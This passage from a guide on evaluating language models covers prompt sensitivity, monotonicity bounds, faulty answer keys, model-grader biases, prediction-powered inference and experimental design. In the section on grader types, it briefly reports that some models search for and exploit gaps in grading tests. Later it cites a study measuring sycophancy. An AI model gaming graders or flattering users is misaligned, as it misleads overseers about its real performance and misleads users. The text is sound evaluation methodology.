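Sensitivity is how much the answers change when the prompt changes slightly. Cybenko and colleagues outline the general method, which is to sample prompts close to a given one and measure how much the answers vary. The tester has to decide what counts as close and whether the right answer should change. When the task is to compute the parity of a binary string, flipping any single digit changes the right answer, so a perfect model is extremely sensitive. If "one year" becomes "two years" in a contract, the expiry date the model gives should change too. Most testers are interested in changes that should make no difference, such as rewording the instructions.

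*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several ways to vary a prompt. Some researchers introduce errors into letters, words or sentences, and others paraphrase the text or change the formatting, answer labels or worked examples. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. Someone has to check that each variant still asks the same question. Rabanser and colleagues give a GAIA-style example that asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A variant mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the model no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

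Testers then summarise the results in different ways, each with a blind spot:

| Metric | Blind spot |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with reworded prompts, divided by accuracy with the originals | New errors and new successes cancel out |
| Gap between the best and worst wording | It tends to grow with the number of wordings tried |
| Share of items with the same answer for every wording | The same wrong answer counts as agreement |

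Rabanser and colleagues used the ratio, capped at 1. Suppose rewording makes the firm's model get ten dates wrong that it previously had right, and ten right that it previously had wrong. The ratio is still 1, which suggests perfect robustness, even though 20 answers changed. The ratios for the 15 agents ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, while misreading a GAIA question can lead an agent to start a different web search.

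A ranking of models based on one prompt wording may not hold for another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* describes a study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which different paraphrases changed the models' ranking. It also cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for an older model, Llama-2-70B-chat.

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) measures agreement more directly. It asks a model for the same number in three wordings and compares the answers. It also asks the model to compare two things, and measures how often the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. For these comparisons, it also checks whether accuracy changes when the question asks for the smaller thing instead of the larger. Testers can measure agreement without knowing the right answer.

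With all these metrics, random variation can look like sensitivity. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of success on every item, whatever the wording, and the tester runs five wordings once each. If the tester picks the best and worst wording separately for each item, the scores will be about 99.8% and 16.8%, which are pass@5 and pass^5. Wording would cause none of this 83-point gap. The gap for Llama-2 may include some of this effect, since it appears to come from a benchmark that *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes as measuring sensitivity item by item.

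A tester can avoid this mistake by also running the same prompt more than once. If the firm's model gives different dates for 6% of contracts when the prompt stays the same and for 10% when the wording changes, then only about 4 points are due to the wording. With 200 contracts, even that difference could be due to chance.

Rigid scoring can also make a model look more sensitive to prompt wording than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and found that much of the reported sensitivity came from scoring methods that marked correct answers wrong because of their form. For example, one wording might lead a model to write "31 March 2027" and another "2027-03-31". If the answer key has the first, an exact-match program will mark the second wrong. The tester should read some of the answers whose scores changed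 before attributing the change to the model.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity here means that accuracy never rises as problems get harder. If accuracy never rises as contracts get longer, the contract firm can choose a maximum length and give anything longer to a paralegal. But if accuracy falls and then rises again, no single cut-off separates the contracts the model handles well from the rest.

Suppose the firm divides its archive into three equal groups and measures an accuracy of 0.95 on short contracts, 0.80 on medium ones and 0.88 on long ones. The rise from 0.80 to 0.88 breaks the pattern. If these figures are exact, the firm would have to change 8% of the answers in one group to remove the rise, or 0.08 / 3 = 2.7% of all answers. But the rise could be partly due to chance, so the firm also has to consider the confidence intervals.

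With intervals of ±0.02, the accuracy on medium contracts is at most 0.82 and the accuracy on long ones is at least 0.86. This leaves a gap of 0.04 that chance doesn't easily explain. The distance to monotonicity is therefore at least

0.04 × 1/3 = 0.0133

If the true accuracies are within the intervals, at least 1.3% of all answers would have to change. With intervals of ±0.05, however, accuracy could be as high as 0.85 on medium contracts and as low as 0.83 on long ones. A steady decline such as 0.95, 0.84, 0.84 then fits all three intervals, so the lower bound is 0.

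A tester can always get a bound of 0 by testing so few items that the intervals are very wide, so a bound of 0 doesn't prove that accuracy declines steadily. Anyone who reports one should also report the width of the intervals. The firm would need up to about 250 contracts per group for intervals of ±0.05 and up to about 1,500 for ±0.02.

#### The linear program

With more than a few levels of difficulty, a computer has to find the smallest change. For level i, let a_i be the measured accuracy, δ_i the margin of error and α_i the share of items at that level. The computer looks for a non-increasing sequence of values m_i, and for amounts t_i ≥ 0 by which these values go outside the intervals:

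minimise Σ α_i t_i

subject to m_i ≥ m_(i+1) and |m_i − a_i| ≤ δ_i + t_i

This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that free software solves quickly. It charges only for moves beyond the intervals, as the appendix of TEL'M describes. The program printed in the main text of TEL'M is different. It keeps every value inside its interval and charges for any move away from the measured accuracy. The two versions give quite different results for the three groups of contracts:

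| Intervals | Charge only for moves beyond the interval | Keep values inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.02 | 0.0133 | No solution |
| ±0.05 | 0 | 0.0267 |

When no steady decline fits the intervals, the printed program can show this but gives no distance. When one fits, the program usually gives a positive number, which a reader could mistake for evidence against monotonicity. A tester who wants to copy the method should follow the appendix instead.

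#### The parity experiment

Cybenko and colleagues used this method in their parity experiment with strings of zeros and ones. The models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with only two layers each. The analysis weights all 38 string lengths equally. Each lower bound has a confidence of about 96%, which is the chance that all 38 of the 99.9% intervals hold at once.

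| Training strings | Lower bound, 1,163 samples per length | Lower bound, 11,628 samples per length |
|---|---|---|
| 8–15 digits ("narrow") | 0.0254 | 0.0368 |
| 8–45 digits ("wide") | 0 | 0 |

The bound for the narrow models rose because the larger samples gave tighter intervals, which leave less room for a steady decline. Some of the rise may instead come from differences between models, because Cybenko and colleagues mention training four models, two of each kind, and may have used a different one for each test.

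These results fit the method in the appendix. The printed program would have found no solution for the narrow models. For the wide models, it would have given exactly 0 only if the 38 measured accuracies had already declined without a reversal.

Cybenko and colleagues meant the experiment to illustrate a method, and tiny models from 2024 are little guide to current ones. A bound of 0 also doesn't mean that a model is good at the task, because a model that guessed at every length would be right about half the time and its accuracy would never rise.

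## Scoring answers when the key or the grader can be wrong

One line of code can reliably check an answer about parity, but few tasks are that easy to score. To score a summary or legal advice, the tester needs a person or another model, and both make mistakes. Even the contract firm's score depends on a paralegal who may have misread some of the dates.

Cybenko and colleagues call a metric first-order if the tester can work it out directly from the prompts and answers, as with "What is the sum of 25 and 48?" A higher-order metric depends on another instrument, such as a compiler, a human rater or a second language model, and someone has to test that instrument too. In one of their examples, a model writes programs to solve planning problems, some of which are too hard to solve exactly. The tester might ask whether, 80% of the time, the model writes a program that comes within 90% of the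 best plan on 95% of problems. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the tester can estimate the best plan.

### What a wrong answer key does to a score

Suppose a task has two possible answers, yes and no. The model's answers match the key on a share p = 0.90 of the items, and the key is right on a share q = 0.95 of them. The tester wants to know the model's true accuracy, r.

Where the key is right, agreeing with it is the same as being right, so the score can mislead only on the 5% of items with a wrong key. If the model agrees with the key on all of these, the score includes 5% too many right answers, and r is 0.85. If it disagrees on all of them, the score leaves out 5% that were right, and r is 0.95. In general, if s is the share of wrong-key items on which the model agrees with the key,

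r = p + (1 − q)(1 − 2s)

Cybenko and colleagues give the same range of 0.85 to 0.95. They add that r = pq = 0.855 if the model's correctness and the key's are independent, but this is a mistake. The product pq counts only the items on which the model agrees with a right key. It leaves out those on which the model is right because it disagrees with a wrong one. The result also depends on which two things are independent:

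| Assumed to be independent | Agreement with wrong keys (s) | True accuracy (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model agrees with the key, and whether the key is right | 0.90 | pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.86 |
| Whether the model is right, and whether the key is right | 0.056 | (p + q − 1)/(2q − 1) = 0.944 |

The second formula follows because the model and the key agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p = rq + (1 − r)(1 − q). This equation assumes the kind of independence that Cybenko and colleagues describe, so their estimate should have been near the top of the range instead of the bottom.

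Neither assumption is very realistic. The first implies that the model repeats 90% of the key's mistakes, which would be strange unless it had learned from the key. The second implies that the model and the key's author never make the same mistake on a difficult item. A better way to measure s is to find some wrong keys and check how often the model agrees with them. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this for reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, perhaps because of contamination, while its peers agreed with 38%. If two models with these rates both scored 0.90 against our key, their true accuracies would be about 0.87 and 0.91.

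With more than two possible answers, a model that disagrees with a wrong key may also be wrong, but the range is still 0.85 to 0.95. If the paralegal found the right date for 95% of the 200 contracts, this range also applies to the firm's score of 90%, and testing more contracts wouldn't narrow it. Re-checking only the 20 contracts on which the model and the paralegal disagreed would find only the paralegal's mistakes that had counted against the model, so the score could only rise. The firm also needs to re-check a random sample of the contracts on which they agreed.

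Wrong keys matter most for the best models. If 5% of a key's answers are wrong, a perfect model would score only 95%, and a model that scored 98% would have to be repeating some of the key's mistakes. Even carefully made keys can have many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, but *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of them. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

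### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it takes in | What it returns | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | The answer and the key, as text | Match or no match | Rejects right answers in a different form |
| Program | Code, a number or a formula, plus tests or rules | Pass or fail, or the share of tests passed | Accepts wrong answers that its tests don't cover, or rejects equivalent ones |
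| Human rater | The question, the answer and a rubric, sometimes a key | A verdict, score or preference | Costs a lot, and reads the rubric differently from other raters |
| Model grader | The same material, in a prompt | A verdict or score | Reacts to irrelevant parts of the prompt and misses small but important differences |

If the key is correct, exact matching can only make a model look worse than it is. Grading programs can accept wrong answers as well as reject correct ones. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier work that added tests to the programming benchmark SWE-bench and exposed incorrect fixes that had passed the original tests. Some models also search for such gaps and exploit them. In physics, rule-based programs sometimes reject a correct formula because it is written in an equivalent form or follows a different convention.

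*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors (such as a wrong reference solution or a missing assumption). Only model errors should count against the model. The firm could sort its 20 apparent errors the same way in an afternoon.

### What sways a model grader

Model graders can assess free-text answers cheaply, but their verdicts can depend on things unrelated to the answer. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested this with questions about videos in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as the grader, kept the answers fixed, and changed only the four worked examples in its prompt. For comparison, two people judged 200 answers from each of two benchmarks, and another model settled their disagreements.

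When three of the four example verdicts were "yes", the grader accepted 86% of the answers on one benchmark, compared with 56.5% for the human consensus. On the other benchmark it accepted 83%, compared with 63.5%. When three of the four were "no", its acceptance rate was within 2 percentage points of the consensus on both benchmarks. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only one set of examples with mostly "yes" verdicts, and that set also had a different mix of question types.

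Balanced examples made the grader's average look right, but its individual judgments were still poor. With one balanced set, the grader accepted 55.5% of the answers on the first benchmark, one point below the consensus. But it wrongly accepted 40 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 42, so it was right only 59% of the time. The two kinds of error nearly canceled out in the average, but they wouldn't for a better model. If people would accept 80% of a new model's answers, a grader with the same error rates would accept about 59%, so an improvement of 23.5 points would look like one of about 4.

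Graders may also see more than the answer, such as the whole discussion when several AI agents discuss a question. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had four open models answer 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, then answer again after seeing six invented responses attributed to "other people". The six responses were all correct, all wrong, or half and half. Graders then rated each final answer from 1 to 5 twice, once with the invented responses visible and once without.

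The four open models also served as graders, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini joined them on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On that test, Mistral 7B tended to rate an answer higher when shown correct responses from others and lower when shown wrong ones. Four graders showed the opposite pattern, and the sixth grader's ratings hardly changed. Averaging the ratings could hide these effects. A tester can avoid them by showing the grader only the question and the answer, or can at least have some answers rated both with and without the other responses.

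The open graders also disagreed a lot when they couldn't see the other responses. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.235. Guerra and colleagues then checked them on answers known to be right or wrong:

| | Average rating of right answers | Average rating of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grader doesn't see the key | 3.91 | 2.32 |
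| Grader sees the key | 4.90 | 1.60 |

Seeing the key more than doubled the gap, so testers who have a key should usually show it to the grader, though the grader will then probably repeat any mistakes in it. These graders were mostly small, older models, and stronger ones may know more of the answers themselves.

### Changes that a grader misses

A grader that gives every answer the same verdict would pass any test of stability. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*A Judge Should Know What Changed*, 2026) therefore tested whether graders also change their verdict when they should. The graders had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. In the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin", changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the scope, and changing "may improve" to "improves" makes the claim stronger. Other edits changed only the formatting, tone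 or order of clauses.

Three people judged 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. Their majority verdict confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim. Seven model graders then scored the sentences in four domains. The researchers converted each grader's scores into verdicts, using a cut-off at which the grader kept the same verdict for at least 90% of the harmless edits.

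On average, the graders kept their verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed it for 56.1%, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, for 9.3%. All seven changed their verdict more often when an edit widened a claim's scope than when it made the claim stronger (38.3% and 26.2% on average). Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time. Chen, Chen and colleagues also write in the abstract that asking a model for accuracy affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways, but they acknowledge later in the paper that they didn't measure this.

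The 31.9% probably understates what the graders detected, since a score can change without crossing the cut-off. Most of the seven were also cheap models, and the study covers only one kind of judgement. But the firm could easily use the same method without new human labels. It could take 50 correct dates, shift each by a year, and count how many of the altered dates its grader rejects.

### How researchers check model-made measurements

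Social scientists have a similar problem when they use language models to label posts or headlines. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 2,143 papers from leading journals and found 27 in which researchers prompted a model to measure a social concept. Those 27 papers contained 50 measurement tasks.

The papers reported no validation for eight of the 50 tasks. For another 28, they reported only one kind of evidence, usually a comparison with reference labels. In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. One prompt, for example, asked whether a post was offensive but didn't explain what counted as offensive.

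The reference labels were often weak too. Some papers didn't report how well human annotators agreed, and others reported only low or moderate agreement. Some checked very small samples, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. A sample that small contains hardly any examples of a rare category.

Many papers reported the percentage of labels on which the model and people agreed, without correcting for chance. Suppose that 90% of the firm's dates are right. A grader that accepts every date would agree with the paralegal 90% of the time but never catch an error. Its kappa, which corrects for chance, would be zero.

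The review covers papers published up to September 2025, and practice may have improved since then. The papers appeared in leading journals, so checks elsewhere may well be weaker.

### Checking a grader against people

A tester can check a grader in five steps:

1. **Write a rubric.** Say what makes an answer acceptable and give examples of borderline cases. The firm has to decide, for instance, whether a date one day early is wrong.
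2. **Label a random subset.** Have at least two people label the same answers without seeing each other's labels or the grader's.
3. **Compare the people.** Calculate kappa and discuss the disagreements. If they come from an unclear rubric, rewrite it and label again.
4. **Compare the grader with the people.** Count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.
5. **Correct the estimate.** Use the errors found in the subset to adjust the score on all the answers.

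Desai, Card and Jacobs recommend much the same for the human labels, and also recommend training the annotators. The International Network asks for a representative sample. If the tester changes the grader's prompt to fix errors found in this sample, the new grader's accuracy on it will be misleadingly high, so a fair check needs labels for new answers.

Suppose that the firm wants to score the model on 2,200 contracts. A model grader reads each contract and decides whether the date is right. The paralegal and a colleague agree on labels for 200 of the contracts, drawn at random:

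| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: right | 178 | 6 |
| Grader: wrong | 2 | 14 |

The grader agrees with the people on 96% of the contracts, and kappa is 0.76. Its acceptance rate is 92%, compared with 90% for the people. But it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong dates, so it would miss nearly a third of the errors the firm most wants to find.

A grader can also reach high agreement with human labels by relying on trivial surface features such as length. Chen, Chen and colleagues used only such features to predict which of two answers was preferred in four public sets of labels. Their predictions were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A tester should therefore compare a grader's agreement with that of a simple rule such as "prefer the longer answer".

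### Prediction-powered inference

The firm now has 200 trustworthy labels and 2,000 cheap ones. With the human labels alone, the margin of error would be about 4 points. With the grader's labels alone, the margin would be smaller but the estimate would be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, combines them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for this case:

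estimate = p̂ − (1/m) × Σ(grader's label − human label)

Here p̂ is the share that the grader accepts among the n answers without human labels, and the sum runs over the m answers that have both. A label is 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". The second term is the grader's average bias. If the grader accepts 93% of the other 2,000 contracts, the estimate is

0.93 − 0.02 = 0.91

The margin of error depends on how much the grader's errors vary. Grader and people disagree on 8 of the 200 contracts, so the variance of the errors is 8/200 − 0.02² = 0.0396. The 95% margin is

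1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07/2,000 + 0.0396/200) ≈ 0.030

The result is 91%, give or take 3 points. The 200 human labels alone give 90%, give or take 4.2 points, and the firm would need about 390 of them to get the margin down to 3 points.

A worse grader could make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. If it accepted 12 wrong dates, rejected 6 right ones, and accepted 94% of the dates in the other contracts, the margin would be 4.3 points, and the firm would do better to ignore it. A grader can't easily improve the estimate for an accurate model, because the human labels are nearly all "right" and already vary little.

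A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (p̂ − grader's average on the human-labelled answers)

The formula ignores the grader when λ = 0 and is the original method when λ = 1. The best λ for the worse grader is about 0.46, which reduces its margin to 3.8 points. For the better grader, the best λ is about 0.77, with a margin of 2.9 points.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, an older method from medical testing, uses the share of right answers that the grader accepts (its sensitivity, q₁) and the share of wrong answers that it rejects (its specificity, q₀):

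estimate = (p̂ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If both shares equal q, this is the formula for an answer key whose mistakes are independent of the model's. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this older method in large samples. The older method is especially unstable for poor graders, because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is close to zero when a grader is nearly guessing. For the video grader with balanced examples, the divisor is about 0.17, so any error in the acceptance rate becomes about six times as large.

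All of these corrections fail if the human-labelled answers aren't typical of the rest, for example because the paralegal labelled only contracts that looked easy.

### Correcting a comparison between models

A grader may judge one model's answers more accurately than another's, so when comparing two models, a correction based on the grader's errors on one may not work for the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The right answers were known, so Fiedler could check each method against the true difference in accuracy, which was 4.8 points in Gemma's favor.

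| Method | Gemma's lead, first grader | Gemma's lead, second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error worse. The confidence intervals for both were entirely on the wrong side of zero. PPI++ found the right winner but greatly overstated its lead. Both graders were close to guessing on Gemma's answers, and Fiedler advises testers to weaken their claims in such cases instead of looking for a better formula. On the mathematics questions, where the graders were better and the two models nearly equal, PPI++ correctly showed almost no difference.

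Fiedler therefore recommends labelling some answers from each model and reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each. This doubles the labelling if each model needs as many labels as one did. A tester who can't label that many answers has little basis for assuming that the grader's error rates are the same for both models.

### When people are wrong too

The methods above treat human labels as the standard, but people make mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human annotators have biases, such as trusting authority and overlooking misinformation, and that graders trained on human labels inherit them. Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this, because it estimates what the same people would have said about all the answers. If the firm's people judge 95% of the dates they check correctly, the true accuracy could be anywhere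 from 86% to 96% when the corrected estimate is 91%.

The firm can estimate how often the paralegal and the colleague are wrong about expiry dates, because the contract determines the correct date. It could ask a lawyer to check a random 50 of the 200 labels. The lawyer may make mistakes too, but presumably fewer, and at some point another check would cost more than the remaining errors.

For a property such as helpfulness, there may be no fact beyond what people think. The tester can still define the property as what a stated group of people would accept under a stated rubric, which makes that group's labels the right standard by definition. Disagreements within the group limit how closely any grader can match its labels. The two people who judged the video answers disagreed on about 15% of them. On each of those answers a grader can agree with only one of the two, so its average agreement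 with them can't exceed about 92.5%.

Some disagreements show that the rubric is incomplete. In the study by Chen, Chen and colleagues, one of the three annotators often thought that an edit making a description more precise changed the sentence's claim, while the other two almost never did. The instructions hadn't covered this, so the researchers dropped those edits instead of letting the majority decide. Land also found benchmark items with no single defensible answer. A tester can accept several answers to such items or leave them out, but leaving them out limits the score to clear cases, as in TASTE.

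## Planning comparisons, prompts and tuning in advance

Even with a perfect grader, the contract firm wouldn't know whether a longer prompt or more reasoning could raise its model's score from 90% to 95%. Changing one thing at a time, rerunning the test and keeping each change that raises the score can miss the best combination, and it tends to make the final score too high. Both problems are easier to prevent before the first run than to fix afterwards.

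### Outcomes, factors and interactions

Design of experiments is the branch of statistics for planning such tests. The outcome is the number that the tester wants to explain, such as accuracy. A factor is anything the tester varies to see how the outcome changes. Cybenko and colleagues suggest several factors for language models, including step-by-step reasoning, the length and complexity of the prompt, and the model itself. The tester keeps everything else the same, so that nothing else can explain a difference in the outcome.

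Suppose the firm is interested in prompt length and reasoning, and the true accuracies are:

| | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 70% | 72% |
| Long prompt | 71% | 90% |

If the firm starts with a short prompt and no reasoning and changes one factor at a time, it finds that reasoning adds 2 points and a long prompt adds 1. It would then expect 70 + 2 + 1 = 73% from both together, but the real figure is 90%. Perhaps the long prompt explains how to add a term to an effective date, which helps only if the model works through the steps. The missing 17 points are an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another:

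90 − 72 − 71 + 70 = 17

A firm that had tested only the first three combinations would probably have decided that neither change was worth paying for.

A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination, and it needs fewer trials. With 200 trials in each of the four cells, the comparison between reasoning and no reasoning uses all 800, 400 on each side. Changing one factor at a time would take 400 trials in each of three cells, or 1,200, for the same precision. However, the factorial comparison gives an average effect of 10.5 points, which describes neither the short prompt (2 points) nor the long one (19 points), so the firm should also look at the individual cells. Interactions need more data than average effects. With 200 different contracts in each cell, the 17-point difference between the two prompts' effects would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

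*PILAPS* (2026), which tests in English and Chinese how well models understand what people imply, found an interaction between a prompt's wording and whether it asked for reasoning. Wording had no overall effect on accuracy, but prompts that asked for reasoning were more sensitive to it than plain prompts. Researchers who varied the wording of only the plain prompts could have concluded that wording hardly matters.

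But testing every combination multiplies the number of trials. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) used 107,500 calls to test only 25 questions in 43 languages, with two models, two kinds of translation, five levels of reasoning effort and five repeats. The design also had a gap, because Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't run without reasoning and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced it in those trials. Claude's results with and without reasoning may therefore differ partly because they come from different models.

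Testers can save trials by running a well-chosen fraction of the combinations. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 optional instructions, such as giving the model a role or asking it to check its work. Each prompt used three of them, which allows 455 combinations. The experiment ran 21, all on the same 200 mathematics problems, so it needed 4,200 trials instead of 91,000. But 21 results are too few to separate the 105 possible interactions between pairs of instructions. It makes sense to use a design like this to find the few factors that matter, then test every combination of those.

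### Choosing the baseline

A comparison also needs a control, a condition that leaves out the factor being studied. The score in that condition is the baseline. In the firm's table, the control is the "no reasoning" column. A control without reasoning is harder to create than it looks, because a model may write out its reasoning even when the prompt asks for only the answer.

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two baselines to measure how much the choice of baseline matters. For the requested baseline, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let it add at most 16 tokens. With the requested baseline, 29 open-weight models gave longer answers to 43% of the questions on each of two mathematics benchmarks,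 and about two thirds of these contained some reasoning.

The most accurate model in the study, Qwen4-Max, gained only 2.7 points from step-by-step reasoning over the requested baseline, but 16.0 points over the forced one. Even with its reasoning mode off, it gave long answers to 79% of the questions under the requested baseline, so that baseline already included most of the effect of step-by-step reasoning. Among the open-weight models, switching the baseline changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. Switching between two prompt templates did so in only 4% to 8% of pairs.

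Both baselines are valid, but they measure different things. The forced baseline measures what written reasoning adds, and the requested baseline measures what a user gains by asking for reasoning instead of a short answer. A buyer needs the baseline that matches how it will run the model. Ariel and colleagues calculated the effect of a mismatch for a team that can use reasoning with only a third of its models and asks the rest for a short answer. If the team picked that third by gains over the forced baseline, it would give up an extra 8.8 points per chosen model on one mathematics benchmark and 13.1 on the other.

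Testers can often estimate the requested figure by multiplying the forced figure by the share of short answers. For Qwen4-Max, this gives 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The estimate failed on a benchmark whose correct answers are often long names, because a long answer there isn't a sign of reasoning.

Ariel and colleagues checked 20 published comparisons of reasoning with direct answers and found that in 16, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the baseline. The problem is likely to grow because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off. Anyone who reports a gain from reasoning should therefore say exactly how they obtained the direct answers.

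### How far the prompt moves scores and rankings

Early models could be extremely sensitive to formatting. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites differences of up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with small changes that preserve the question's meaning. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in points, on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

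| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is for the worst change of its kind on each benchmark, so a typical change causes a smaller drop. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once, so some of the drops will be due to chance.

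They found that a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The ranking counts as altered even if two models with nearly equal scores swap places, so the correlations between the rankings before and after a change are more informative. Without worked examples in the prompt, these were only 0.63 to 0.67 for added quotation marks and line breaks, but 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and spaces around punctuation. The changes also interacted, so their effects don't simply add up. Pairs of changes cut the accuracy of one small model by up to about 45%, and the effect of a pair depended on which change came first.

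Hua and colleagues found more reassuring evidence, tracing much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring. On one science benchmark, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates was 0.30 with automatic scoring and 0.92 with a model grader. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Hua and colleagues varied the phrasing and the answer format, and paraphrases also did little harm to most of the models in *Brittlebench*. Individual answers were less stable than the averages. When people graded the answers in Hua and colleagues' study, only 73% of the questions had the same verdict for all 12 templates.

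Wording can also change the size of a measured effect. *AfriSyCo* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what a user asserts. The effect of an assertive framing was 42.5 points with one family of prompts, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. All three results are evidence that the effect exists, but a study that used only one family would have given a misleading idea of its size.

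It is sensible to treat prompt wording as a factor and test several versions. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found that sensitivity to prompt format ranged from almost nothing to enough to dominate the average score. It recommends reporting results for several formats and publishing the templates. The tester should choose the templates before seeing any scores, because otherwise they may be tempted to keep the ones that favour a particular model.

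### The same prompt or the best prompt for each model

The best prompt for one model can be a poor one for another, as *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) found. Someone comparing models therefore has to choose between giving them all the same prompt and finding the best prompt for each.

Identical prompts show which model does better with that prompt. The firm needs to know this if it is putting a new model into software whose prompt it can't change. Separate prompts show which model does better after someone has adapted the prompt to it, which suits a firm that will choose one model and build its reminder system around it, or a government that wants to know what a model could do for a determined criminal. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts either approach, depending on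 the goal, but says that the scoring must be the same for all models.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much the choice matters. They ran six models on seven benchmarks with the standard prompt of the HELM collection and with four alternatives. With the best of the five for each model, average accuracy rose by 6 points, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Three of the reversals were:

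| Benchmark | Standard prompt | Best prompt for each model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini 77.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.6%, o3 Mini 78.4% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.0%, GPT-4o 81.1% | GPT-4o 90.7%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.2% |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini 34.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35.3%, o3 Mini 34.7% |

Asking the models to reason step by step accounted for nearly all the improvement. It raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%, and automatic searches for better prompts reached only 66.3%. The smallest gain was for o3 Mini, which reasons without being told to. Using the standard prompt had in effect meant comparing a model that was reasoning with several that weren't.

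The last row shows a 13-point lead shrinking to a tie rather than a reversal, because each MedCalc-Bench score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Aali and colleagues kept the test items out of the automatic searches, but then chose the best of the five methods by test score, which makes the best-prompt figures slightly too high. This effect is too small to explain the reversal on GSM8K.

A best-prompt comparison is also unfair if one model's prompt gets more tuning than the others. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, and found that one developer optimising its own prompt can move the ranking by several places. The firm could avoid this by using the same tuning procedure and number of attempts for every model.

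### Elicitation and the three-way split

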